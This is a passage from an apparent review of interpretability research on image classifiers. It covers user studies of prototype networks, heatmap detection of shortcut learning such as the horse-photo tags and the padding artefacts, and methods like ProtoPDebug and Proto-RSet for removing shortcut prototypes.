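*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that these tasks don't suit prototype models. People are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The participants also did not see the similarity scores that ProtoPNet uses to classify images, so the display may have put prototypes at a disadvantage. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelming. In the main study, participants judged only the last two branching points.

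People valued the explanations even though the explanations did little to help them catch mistakes. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### Later studies of prototype models

Newer prototype methods have not solved this problem. *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to an already trained network, reports that users were confident in correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones. They did better than chance when choosing between explanations for the network's top two classes.

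Other studies asked participants for their opinions. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), which introduced ProtoViT, participants rated ProtoViT's reasoning as clearer than ProtoPNet's. Most commented that ProtoPNet's prototypes were too broad to show which part of the bird mattered. ProtoViT's explanations may well be an improvement, but the experiment by Kares and colleagues gives reason for caution, because satisfaction had little to do with performance in that experiment.

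There is even less evidence from medicine. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) applied ProtoPNet to breast masses in mammograms. In a clinical assessment, a radiologist found its explanations plausible and useful for malignant masses but not for benign ones. This kind of assessment measures plausibility and does not show whether the explanations improve diagnoses.

*Deep Prototype Learning* (November 2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only two studies that tested prototype explanations with people. One had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. The middle step makes it possible to tell whether an improvement comes from the explanations or from seeing the model's predictions.

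Showing people similar training images may not require a prototype network. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing the training images closest to the input.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps revealed

Heatmaps have worked better when researchers used them to look for shortcuts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of many small patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, and both classifiers recognised horses well.

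The relevance maps showed that the two classifiers relied on different parts of some horse photographs. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the pattern.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" much lower but hardly affected the network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

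The neural network had also learned a shortcut. It needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers missed this when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the relevance maps of a class into groups of similar ones. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

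In one of the original Grad-CAM experiments, the maps for a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training images came from an image search, in which 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses to the training set raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82 to 90 per cent.

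Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, studied three biases in networks that detect cancer in microscope images of tissue:

- In one dataset, the label depended only on the cell at the centre of each image. The relevance maps were concentrated there, and the network sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. Training on random crops instead spread the relevance out and improved a measure of how well the network detects cancer by 5 per cent.
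- The researchers added a square of 5 by 5 pixels, in a colour close to that of the tissue, to the corner of every cancer image. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on test images with the same mark, and its maps highlighted the square.
- They left dead tissue out of the training images. The network then mistook large parts of such tissue for cancer, and the maps showed where.

The second experiment also shows the value of fine maps, because the square covers only 25 of the image's 40,000 pixels, much less than one cell of a typical Grad-CAM grid. But Hägele and colleagues knew about all three biases before they looked at the maps. Their results show that the maps contained the evidence, but they don't establish that a pathologist without this knowledge would have noticed it.

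### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in X-rays, unaware that it relies on a tag added by one hospital. To simulate this, they trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class, they added a tag or stripes, or blurred the background. They counted a network as relying on the artefact if adding it to images of other classes changed the network's answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. For comparison, they used normal networks that ignored the artefacts.

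The table shows the structural similarity of the maps in three comparisons for the tag on hand X-rays. A value of 1 means the maps are identical.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
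| Shortcut network's map of an untagged image, against the normal network's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also partly highlight it when the network ignores it (second row). An engineer who saw a map like those in the second row could wrongly conclude that a sound network was defective.

The last row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. For three of the methods, the similarity is low, so the two networks' maps differ. But noisy maps get low values on this measure anyway, and the engineer has no normal network to compare with. A difference also could not point to the tag, because the images don't contain one. The blurred background was even harder to detect than the tag, and was hard to detect with any of the methods even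 when the researchers knew it was there.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, also said whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut, and others did not. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, with warning |
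|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad had some effect, since people without a warning rated the shortcut network 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and TCAV. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the prediction, so it can expose a shortcut only if someone thinks to test for it.

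These results are compatible with the successes. The tag on the horse photographs was small, visible and obviously unrelated to horses, and the researchers happened to inspect images that contained it. A user who sees only images without the artefact can't notice it, and a blurred background doesn't stand out as a separate object. The aeroplane padding is an intermediate case, because it was visible on the maps but people overlooked it until software grouped them.

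Heatmaps are therefore most useful for checking a shortcut that someone already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them for images that contain the suspected artefact and for the class it is tied to. Because heatmaps can give false alarms, the user should then edit the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, to see whether the classifier's answer changes.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But even if an explanation contains enough information to score well, a person may not notice that information.

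### Removing a shortcut through its prototype

Finding a shortcut with a heatmap does not remove it from the network. Removing a shortcut is easier in a text classifier, where each word is a separate input that can be deleted, than in an image classifier, which has no separate input for something like snow. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, online workers looked at LIME's explanations for a classifier that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and marked words that should not matter. After three rounds of deleting these words and retraining, which took a little under 11 minutes of the workers' time, the classifier did much better on new web pages.

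A prototype network comes closer to this, because a shortcut may have its own prototype. *Tell me why* (2025) describes a model in which one prototype responded to writing in the image, such as a photographer's signature. ProtoPDebug, from *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), lets users click on prototypes that respond to the wrong thing and then retrains the network to avoid them. One click can save users from marking the same artefact by hand in many images.

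Retraining is slow and may not fully remove the prototype. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by calculating many good versions of the last layer in advance. They keep the convolutional layers and the prototypes fixed, find the best weights $w^*$, and approximate the training loss $\ell$ around them with a quadratic function. All weights *w* with a loss of at most θ then satisfy

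$$\tfrac{1}{2} (w - w^*)^T H (w - w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This set is an ellipsoid. To remove prototype *j*, the method, Proto-RSet, looks for points in the ellipsoid with $w_j = 0$. If there are none, it warns the user that the network cannot do without the prototype at the chosen level of loss.

To test this, they added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each. They then asked 31 people without special training to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, people removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes. The table compares the computing time and the change in accuracy when different methods removed the same prototypes.

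| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Set the weights to zero, retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet did, but in other tests the retraining let "removed" prototypes regain some weight.

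The study shows that ordinary users can remove a shortcut quickly once they know what it looks like. It does not test whether they would have found the squares themselves. Accuracy hardly changed, so there is no sign that the corrected networks recognised birds better.

Donnelly and colleagues also removed prototypes from a network that classifies skin growths. Of its 21 prototypes, 10 either lay outside the growth or duplicated another. They removed nine of these, and accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet warned against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

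Proto-RSet's warning against removing a prototype is presented as an advantage, but the more useful a shortcut is in training, the more likely the warning is to appear when a user tries to remove it. This is because the method keeps the loss on the training data low, and a strong shortcut lowers that loss. The user has to decide whether the prototype shows a real sign of disease or an accident of the dataset.

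Deleting prototypes also works only if the shortcut is confined to a few of them, which is not true of the watermark on the horse photographs or the JPEG compression. If a prototype mixes a shortcut with a useful feature, deleting the prototype removes both.

Splitting a mixed prototype may be better. Michalski and colleagues tested their splitting tool with 54 people, who looked at the ten most mixed prototypes in networks for birds, cars and pets. For birds, people judged 92 per cent of these prototypes inconsistent and, after splitting them, rated 88 per cent as more consistent. The work took about six minutes, and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent.

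The results were weaker for pets, where people often disagreed about how to sort the patches, perhaps because some prototypes mixed more than two things. The study had no control group that saw prototypes split at random, so some of the ratings may reflect an expectation that the split had worked. Participants judged only whether the prototypes looked more consistent, not whether they made the network's errors easier to notice.
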